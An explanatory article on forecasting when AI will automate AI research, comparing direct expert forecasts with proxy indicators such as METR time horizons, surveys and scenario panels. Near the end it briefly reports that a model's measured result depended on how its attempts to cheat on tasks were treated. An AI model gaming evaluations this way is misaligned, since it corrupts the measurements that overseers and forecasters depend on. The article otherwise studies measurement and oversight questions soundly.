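# Forecasting automated AI research directly versus through proxy indicators

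## What does it mean to forecast automated AI research directly or through an indicator?

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of developing AI, from choosing ideas to running experiments and analysing results. Companies that build AI already give parts of this work to their own models, and OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forecasters want to know how far and how fast this will go because AI systems that help build better AI systems could speed up the whole field, leaving people less time to understand and control what they are building.

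A direct forecast of automated AI research gives a probability or date for the outcome itself, such as a 30% chance that AI does nearly all the research at some company by the end of 2028. A proxy forecast starts from a proxy indicator (or "indicator"), a quantity that is easier to measure, such as a test score, and adds an assumption about what its value implies for the outcome. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that experts mostly forecast by extending lines on graphs of whatever is easy to measure. It calls the danger in this "streetlighting" and proposes, as a remedy, a list of research tasks that people could track one by one.

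### The work of AI research

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) describes the work that AI would have to take over. He interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days, sorted the work they described into four main stages, and recorded how easily they thought AI could do each part.

| Stage | What people do | Ease of automation, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Set a research direction; turn it into a plan of experiments | Direction: hard. Detailed plans: unclear |
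| Designing experiments | Write a first working version; make code efficient; debug | First versions and debugging: easier. Efficiency work: unclear |
| Running experiments | Allocate computing power; watch training runs for faults | Watching runs: easier. Allocation: unclear |
| Analysing results | Decide whether results bear out the idea, and why | Hard |

The stages form a loop, and a researcher may start a smaller loop at any point. For example, a researcher coding a new model design might get a strange result, guess at the cause, and run a small experiment to test the guess before returning to the original experiment. Most of the interviewees also mentioned reading other people's work and talking to colleagues, which are not part of the four stages.

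Six of the eight stressed that choosing ideas matters enormously to a project, yet it seems to take up little dedicated time. Most of the day goes to engineering and debugging. An AI system that did all the coding could therefore take over most of the working hours and still leave people to make the decisions that determine whether a project is worthwhile. Owen says it is unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster projects.

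The four stages are a rough description of the work, based on eight interviews that are now old. All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, which looks right so far. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, keep essentially the same four stages but add that the work itself may change, with people spending more of their time checking what AI has done.

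### Extent, output and pace

"AI does AI research" can mean at least three things: extent, the share of AI research work that AI does; output, the finished research that AI produces; and pace, how fast AI systems improve as a result. Chan and colleagues also treat the extent of automation and its effect on AI progress as separate things to measure.

Suppose a laboratory has fifty researchers and one computing cluster, which can finish twenty large experiments a month and always has a full queue. The laboratory then hands 90% of its working hours to AI agents, which write the code, launch the runs, watch for crashes and draft the analyses. A few people still choose the experiments. Extent has risen from zero to 90%, and output has risen too, since agents now produce most of the laboratory's results. But the cluster still finishes twenty experiments a month, and the experiments are no better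 or worse than before, so the laboratory's models improve at the same speed and pace is unchanged.

The principle behind this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a project's elapsed time by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

With f at one half and s at 10, the project runs about 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could at most double its speed. But f is measured in elapsed time, not labour. In the invented laboratory, people already did their coding while the queue was full, so f is close to zero even though AI does 90% of the work. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, use Amdahl's law to describe one of several futures that experts brought to a workshop in July 2025. Others at the workshop expected AI to clear each bottleneck in turn, with progress compounding.

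A milder version of the same gap appeared at a real company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives two figures from the resulting study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who used the company's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The staff figure estimates uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise the speed or output of human researchers, while the benchmark figure is much closer to a measure of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto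 freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought little of the staff polls because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain does not amount to the acceleration of a company.

### Resolution, link and measurement error

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution, a procedure that settles whether the event happened. Direct forecasts of automated AI research are hard to resolve because reasonable people could disagree about whether AI "does the research" at a given laboratory in 2028, and most of them would not have the access needed to check.

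Proxy forecasts are usually easy to resolve because somebody publishes a number. The difficulty lies in the link, which is the assumed relation between the indicator's value and the outcome, and in measurement error, which is the difference between the indicator's recorded value and the quantity it stands for. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks with more data. Systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction, so more data of the same kind won't remove it. The indicator that forecasters of automated research use most has both kinds of error.

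### The time horizon

That indicator is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, introduced the measure. Estimating it takes four steps.

1. **Collect tasks.** The original set had 170, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. A short one asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds. A long one asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a trading program and takes eight hours.
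2. **Time people on them.** METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all. Where good timings were missing, researchers supplied an estimate.
3. **Run the AI.** Each model tries each task several times, about eight in the original study, and every try counts as a success or a failure.
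4. **Fit a curve.** A logistic regression relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

In symbols, the chance p that a model succeeds at a task which takes people a time t is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

For each model, the regression estimates a slope β, which sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and a 50% time horizon h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives log t = log h − 1.386/β, in natural logarithms, where t is the 80% horizon. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.86 would succeed at about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

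METR does not use release dates in the fit. It then plots each model's horizon against the date its developer announced the model, and forecasters extend the exponential trend in that plot.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. AI agents usually finish much faster than people do. A model with this horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks in the range of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

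The horizon also depends on whose times are used to measure the tasks. METR's paid testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert who knows the project would need. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. This difference is a systematic error if the horizon is meant to represent an experienced researcher's work. Random error is also large, and METR (2026) puts its error bars at roughly a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for the newest models.

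In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define a model's horizon using a function p(t), the model's average chance of success over all tasks of human length t in some population of tasks. The horizon at success rate q is the t at which p(t) equals q. A horizon therefore depends on the population of tasks. METR, for example, found horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software. Nguyen and Fithian also reanalysed METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks, 29% of which have a time that an expert set, and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

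### How far each indicator lies from the outcome

Some common indicators require more assumptions than others to forecast automated research. This is one reasonable ordering, from most assumptions to fewest.

| Indicator | Quantity | What remains to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Processing capacity that goes into training | How much ability a given amount of it buys |
| Benchmark scores | Share of fixed test problems that a model solves | That the problems resemble research |
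| Time horizon | Length of task at a set success rate | That real research tasks behave like test tasks |
| Share of code written by AI | Actual use inside a company | That code stands for the rest of the work |
| Uplift | Gain in researchers' speed or output | That faster people make for faster progress |
| Finished research | Results that AI produced and experts can judge | That the results improve AI systems |

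Computing power is the indicator furthest from automated research, and the link between them is mostly guesswork. A forecaster can project its growth years ahead, but then has to decide how much computing power equals a good researcher, which Epoch AI says people do on "vibes". Benchmarks test ability, though often only on a narrow range of tasks. The recent acceleration that Epoch AI found in several capability measures is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The share of code written by AI reflects real use, and Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for new code at Google, but writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

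Indicators closer to automated AI research can appear later, be harder to obtain, or be less reliable than more distant ones. Toner and colleagues point out that tests of ability can be leading indicators, because a model can do a task before anyone relies on it for that task. Signs from inside companies reflect real use, but they tend to trail events and are hard to collect consistently, and companies may not want to share them. METR had more access to Anthropic than outsiders normally get, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An informal poll about uplift concerns something closer to the outcome than a time horizon does, but it relies on answers that people gave with little effort, whereas a model's time horizon is based on roughly a thousand scored runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough and propose using several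 with different weaknesses.

The order of the indicators depends slightly on the outcome being forecast. The share of code is mainly useful for forecasting extent, while finished research is output almost by definition. A well-measured uplift would probably be more useful than either for forecasting pace.

### One concern, two questions

One concrete worry is that AI will soon do nearly all the research at a leading AI company. This worry is about how much of the research AI does, and a direct question about it might read as follows.

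*Will AI systems do at least 90% of the research work at any of five named developers, over three consecutive months ending by 31 December 2028? The question resolves yes if, by 30 June 2029, an independent auditor with access to the developer's records publishes that finding. The auditor counts work in the hours that skilled people would have needed for it, and must find AI doing at least half at each of the four stages. Otherwise it resolves no.*

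As a question about a time horizon:

*Will METR publish, by 31 December 2028, an 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours for any AI model? METR's central estimate settles the matter.*

Kwa and colleagues count 167 hours as a working month. Anyone could check METR's number in a minute. The direct question is about the outcome we care about, but it resolves "no" if developers don't let an auditor in, regardless of what has happened inside their companies, so a forecaster who answers it is partly forecasting whether developers will allow an audit.

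To get from the horizon question to the direct one, a forecaster has to assume all of the following.

1. **The recorded horizon is about right.** METR warned in 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since published an update, which adds much longer tasks.
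2. **Test tasks stand for real ones.** METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data that OpenAI and Google have released that horizons on real work there are far shorter than the benchmark implies.
3. **Skill at coding extends to choosing ideas and judging results.** This looks doubtful at present. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
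4. **A month is the right threshold.** Toner and colleagues suggest that high degrees of automation will probably need reliable work on tasks of several months or longer.
5. **80% is reliable enough.** If people must check everything, the checking may eat up the gain, a point that four of Owen's interviewees raised.
6. **Companies will use the ability.** AI agents need computing power, and so do the experiments.
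7. **The dates line up.** Adoption takes time, which would put the outcome after the horizon. But companies use new models internally before they release them, which could put it earlier than METR's public figures suggest.

A forecaster who cared about pace would need one more assumption, that no bottleneck like the cluster in the invented laboratory absorbs the gain.

These assumptions can be boiled down to two conditional forecasts, that is, probabilities of one event on the supposition that another has or has not happened. Write H for a yes on the horizon question and A for the automation itself. Then

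P(A) = P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H).

Suppose two forecasters both give H a 70% chance, and A a 5% chance if H fails. If H holds, the first gives A a 40% chance and the second gives it 80%. Their overall probabilities for A are then about 30% and 58%. They agree about METR's graph, so this gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely automation is given H.

### Safety thresholds and policy

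Several AI companies' safety frameworks require stronger precautions once AI research is automated to a certain degree, and policymakers may set similar legal thresholds. Both must choose whether to define the threshold by the outcome itself or by an indicator. An indicator is easy to check, but it may trigger precautions too early or too late if its assumed link to the outcome is wrong. Defining the threshold by the outcome addresses the real concern directly, but people then argue about whether a company has crossed it. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). With any realistic margin of error, that estimate can't establish whether the true factor was above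 or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Policy planners have more difficulty with lead time. Rules and institutions take years to build, which favours indicators that move early, but those mostly have the weakest links to the outcome.

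## What happens when forecasters are asked about the outcome itself?

The largest collection of direct forecasts about AI comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who recently published at leading machine-learning venues. Two of its questions cover all human work, including AI research. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

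| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts published the latest survey only in September 2026, and its dates are taken secondhand from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

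Each date is the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of the outcome. In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of answers, each with a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves to get the combined forecast. Most respondents saw only some of the questions, so the 2023 dates are based on answers from 1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations.

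The respondents are researchers in general, and most of them don't work where AI research is being automated fastest. Portfolio reports that the latest survey had a response rate of 10% and that its authors think it under-represents people at frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the relevant venues. The answers also predate the rise in AI-written code at Anthropic. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the share of the company's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

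### Questions about AI research

The 2023 survey also included questions specifically about AI research. Grace and colleagues listed 39 tasks and asked how soon AI could do each one. They counted a task as feasible once a top lab with ample resources would need no more than a year to build a system for it, if it decided to try. One task was to take a machine learning research question stated in one sentence, run a study, and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, all without further human input. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, but this research task was not one of them.

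Less than three years later, something close to it had happened. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. This falls slightly short of the milestone because workshops usually have a lower bar than the conferences that host them, and one accepted paper is little evidence of how often the pipeline fails. Still, the result suggests that the forecast was too slow.

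Grace and colleagues also asked when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. In their chart of the results, AI researcher comes last of the four, and later than the date for machines doing every task. The two averages can't both be right, because a machine that does every task better than people can also do an AI researcher's tasks. But perhaps no individual contradicted themselves, since AI Impacts gives each question to a random subset of people. People skipped one version of the AI researcher question more often than any other question in the survey, with about 10% leaving it blank.

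Respondents also read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

### Panels and insiders

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel started in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, and 60 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by scoring in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their forecasting record is therefore mainly in geopolitics.

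The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

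The 2050 figure is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. With that included, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them, so it is only approximate.)

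AGI in this sense is a poor proxy for automated AI research. AI might take over AI research decades before it can match the best lawyers and accountants, in which case the panel's date would be far too late for automated research. A system could also meet the definition without fully automating research, because the definition allows it to fail at 10% of an occupation's tasks. For AI researchers, those tasks could include choosing which ideas to pursue.

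Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast something much closer to automated AI research itself. The Decoder, a news site, reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Clark sees far more of the relevant work than most of the people AI Impacts surveyed. But this is one person's opinion, and he has a large stake in a company that would profit if investors believed the forecast.

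In the most recent poll, held from 1 to 9 October 2026, the technology news outlet Cybernews surveyed only 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. One question was about recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Respondents disagreed about whether this capability already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 26.2% thought it did, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years.

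### How wording moves the answer

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. The date for tasks moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A reader's idea of what researchers expect would therefore depend heavily on which of the two questions they saw.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. People may think of an occupation as more than the sum of its tasks. The questions also differed in their instructions and placement. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question came after a series of questions about specific jobs, including one that the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated.

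Forecasts also depend on whether respondents give a year or a probability. In 2023, half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and gave years, answering questions like "how many years until there is a 50% chance?" The other half got fixed years and gave probabilities. The 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's.

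This makes any single direct forecast hard to trust. Changes over time may be more informative, since wording effects should partly cancel when AI Impacts repeats the same question. The dates for tasks and occupations have both moved earlier in each survey since 2022. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved more than 25 years later, so even the direction of change has depended on the question. The occupations figures for those years came from only about 100 and 200 people, which could explain some of the difference.

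### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, asked a question that bears more directly on research. Panelists read three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI automates basic research tasks and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard problems in a new way. In the rapid one, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. It first reported the average answers as probabilities, giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

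Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slow scenario already includes a great deal of progress. Panelists could not choose a scenario with less, and the label "slow" might have raised their expectations. Bouchard argued that the institute should at least have reported the chance that each scenario is the best match of the three.

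One of the LEAP report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that the results needed the "best matching" qualifier but defended the scenarios. The author argued that panelists who expected progress slower than the slow scenario could still choose it as the best match, and that adding more scenarios would have made a long question longer. The author also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The scenarios do cover every possible future, but that doesn't rule out the bias that worried Bouchard. Testing for it requires asking a similar group a different version of the question, which is how AI Impacts discovered its 69-year gap.

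Bouchard's later objection was more serious. Panelists had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

To see how much this matters, let p be a panelist's probability that progress will really be rapid. Suppose that a share a of the panel would choose "rapid" if it is, and a share b would choose it even if it isn't. The share that the panelist should expect is then

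s = p·a + (1 − p)·b, so p = (s − b)/(a − b).

If the panel judges perfectly, a is 1, b is 0, and an answer of 23% means that p is 23%. If a is 85% and b is 15%, the same answer means that p is about 11%. The institute didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can calculate p from its figure. Some panelists may also have given the probability of the outcome itself without noticing that the question was about votes.

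The author defended the format by arguing that a future vote lets the Forecasting Research Institute score the question and reward accuracy. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. In December 2025 the institute revised its report to say that experts expect 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project.

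### Who decides whether it has happened?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the company's research priorities. If a forecaster had earlier given a 40% chance that OpenAI would have such a system by then, should the question now resolve yes?

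OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the measurements and announced the result. Help Net Security, a security news site, reported that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Interns also need help and make mistakes, so this evidence doesn't show that the claim is false, but a reasonable person could resolve the question either way.

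There are three main ways to settle such a question, and each has a different weakness.

| Who or what decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Sees the work itself | Chooses the definition and has an interest in the answer |
| A panel of experts | Can weigh many kinds of evidence | Sees mostly what developers publish |
| A fixed test | Anyone can check the result | May miss the outcome that people care about |

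Developers have the best evidence, but their figures depend heavily on what they count as work done by AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a scale with six levels of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that over 90% of its AI research and development work is at or above the level called "AI collaborates". The share that AI completes with only high-level human supervision was 26% in August 2026. A question about whether AI does most of the research at Anthropic would resolve yes by the first measure and no by the second. OpenAI uses a different measure and counts 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. By that count, AI would account for 85% of all workdays, but nobody knows how the value of an agent's workday compares with that of a researcher's.

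A developer can also have conflicting incentives. Announcing a milestone may please investors, but a company has a reason to deny that it has crossed a threshold in its own safety framework.

An expert panel is more independent, and the LEAP question about AGI relies on one. If the panel's members disagree about the present as much as the researchers in the Cybernews poll did, the result may depend on who is on the panel that year. A forecaster would then have to predict who will be on the panel and how they will judge, as well as progress in AI.

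Forecasters have much less room to argue over how a direct question resolves if it uses a fixed test, such as whether a named conference accepts an AI-written paper. But this makes the question a proxy forecast, because it relies on the test to stand for the outcome, which direct forecasts were supposed to avoid. A system could get a paper accepted while people still do nearly all the research at every AI company.

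Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments produced the first superforecasters, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that organisers can score most strictly tend to be narrow, while the ones people most want answered tend to be too vague to score. LEAP's question about METR's time horizon can be scored strictly because a published number will settle it, but "Will AI transform AI research by 2030?" is too vague. More careful criteria help but can also bring in side issues, as they did in the audit question in the previous section. The LEAP author replied to Bouchard that no single question can satisfy every reasonable demand, so a survey should contain a mixture.

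### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to avoid the problem by scoring forecasts without resolving the questions. It rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. It is an "intersubjective" method, meaning that it compares people's forecasts with one another. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list such methods among five kinds of evidence for identifying skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve.

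Suppose two groups of superforecasters each estimate the chance that AI will do nearly all the research at some company by the end of 2035. Neither group can see the other's answers. A member of the first group who answers r receives a penalty of (r − m)², where m is the second group's median, so their best answer is the value they expect m to have. If they think the second group is skilled, honest and has the same evidence, that value is also their best estimate of the chance itself. Because the penalty depends on m and not on the outcome, the organisers can pay everyone this week instead of in 2036.

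Scoring two groups on how closely their forecasts agree removes the need to wait for the outcome, and it gives people a reason to think hard about a question that may never resolve. But if both groups make the same mistake, both get full marks. They would score equally well by agreeing on 10% or on 50%, so the method relies on the truth being the easiest answer to agree on. The groups also still have to guess what "nearly all the research" means, and they may settle on the most common reading without anyone stating it.

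For automated AI research in particular, the method also discourages people from using private evidence. Suppose a forecaster at an AI company believes, from what she has seen at work, that the chance is 60%. She expects the other group, which has only public information, to say 25%. She therefore expects a penalty of 0.35², or about 0.12, if she answers honestly, and none if she answers 25%. The method would reward her for leaving her most valuable information out of her forecast.

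LEAP's scenario question differs because its panelists predict the judgment of people looking back from the end of 2030, so new evidence can prove the panelists wrong. Reciprocal scoring compares two forecasts made at the same time. It seems most useful for keeping forecasters careful while they wait for a real resolution, and it seems a poor replacement for one.

### What direct forecasts can use

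Despite these problems, asking about the outcome directly has advantages. Nobody has to specify how an indicator relates to the outcome, such as how many hours of time horizon equal a research team. Forecasters can also consider evidence that no indicator records, such as how often researchers overrule an agent's choice of experiment, whether a laboratory's computing queue is full, or how likely a company is to pause after an accident.

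Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions*, for example, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The forecast is based partly on METR's time-horizon graph and partly on an impression that harder-to-measure qualities, such as situational awareness, are improving about as fast. The author also allows for a speed-up from AI improving itself, but calls this one of the largest gaps in his understanding. He separately forecasts adoption, giving an even chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do these jobs to doing half of them. That delay would probably be much shorter in AI research, because the companies that build the systems would also use them.

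But this forecast still relies on a link between METR's graph and the outcome. The author now makes that link by judgment, which is harder for anyone else to check. The same is probably true of many survey respondents, since they have seen the graphs too. A direct forecast is therefore much more useful when the forecaster explains it. Two people who both give a 30% chance may disagree about almost everything else, and without their reasons, no one can tell which of them should change their mind when the next model comes out.

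## How does a forecast built on an indicator reach the outcome?

A proxy forecast puts the link in writing, where other people can check it. The forecaster states how likely each value of the indicator is by some date, and how likely the outcome is at each of those values. With x for the indicator's value and A for the outcome, the forecast is

P(A) = Σ P(x) × P(A | x),

where Σ means adding up over every possible value of x.

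Suppose the indicator is METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2028, and A is AI doing nearly all the research at some company by then. A forecaster gives a 30% chance to a horizon below 167 hours, 45% to one between 167 and 2,000 hours, and 25% to anything longer. She thinks A has a 5%, 30% and 70% chance in those cases, respectively. Her forecast for A is then 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70, or about 33%.

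Published models rarely give a probability for every value. Most of them choose a threshold and assume that the outcome arrives when the indicator gets there, so doubt about the link becomes doubt about where the threshold is. If the horizon today is h₀, the threshold is h₁ and the doubling time is D, the wait is

T = D × log₂(h₁/h₀).

### Three sources of error

Each quantity in this formula can be wrong. The doubling time may change, which is an error in the indicator's future path. Today's recorded horizon may be off, which is measurement error. And the threshold may be in the wrong place, which is an error in the link. If these errors are independent, the typical error in the wait is roughly

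√(n²·d² + D²·m² + D²·k²),

where n is the number of doublings still to go, d is the typical error in the doubling time, and m and k are the typical errors in today's horizon and in the threshold, both counted in doublings.

Suppose that seven doublings remain and that each takes four months, give or take one. Uncertainty about the doubling time then contributes an error of 7 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic measurement error in the human task times moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months.

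The link from the indicator to the outcome is much less certain. AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about three years, came with a separate forecast of when this would start. In that forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a range for the horizon an AI system would need. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, which implies a typical error of about 5.4 doublings of the horizon, or 22 months in the forecast date.

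The total uncertainty is about 23 months, and nearly all of it comes from the link between the indicator and the outcome. Halving the uncertainty about the threshold would reduce the total to about 14 months, while halving the uncertainty about the doubling time would reduce it by less than a month.

A proxy forecast is more accurate than a direct one when this total is smaller than the direct forecast's typical error. Nobody knows that error, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Two ways of asking AI Impacts' question about all tasks gave dates 17 years apart, far more than 23 months, but the comparison is weak. That question covered every kind of human work, and the 23 months include only the uncertainty that Lifland allowed for. A direct forecaster at an AI company might well be off by less than two years.

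Some measurement error can also cancel out. If METR's human times are all twice as long as an expert's would be, today's horizon is twice as high as it should be, but so is a threshold in METR's own units. The error matters only when a forecaster takes the horizon from METR and the threshold from real work.

### From 16 hours to a working year

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Two natural thresholds are a working month (167 hours), which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a working year (2,000 hours), which is 7.0 doublings away.

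The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit. METR's current estimates, released in January (METR, 2026), put it at 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), gives estimates between these two. After METR's release, Kokotajlo settled on four months and Lifland on four and a half.

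| Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (spring 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |

The dates count from March 2026. At a doubling time of four months, moving the threshold from a month to a year adds 14 months, slightly more than the gap between the dates the fastest and slowest trends give for the one-month threshold. Requiring 80% reliability would add 6 to 13 months, depending on the doubling time, because Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which is two doublings further back.

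The starting value is only a lower bound, and measurements of newer models have further problems. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

It is also unclear which doubling time will hold. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January release, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November 2026 update doesn't support this prediction so far. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but this applies mainly to work that a computer can check, so the threshold remains as uncertain as before.

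### The AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

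Their simpler method, "time-horizon extension", has six steps.

1. **Take the current horizon.** They started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.
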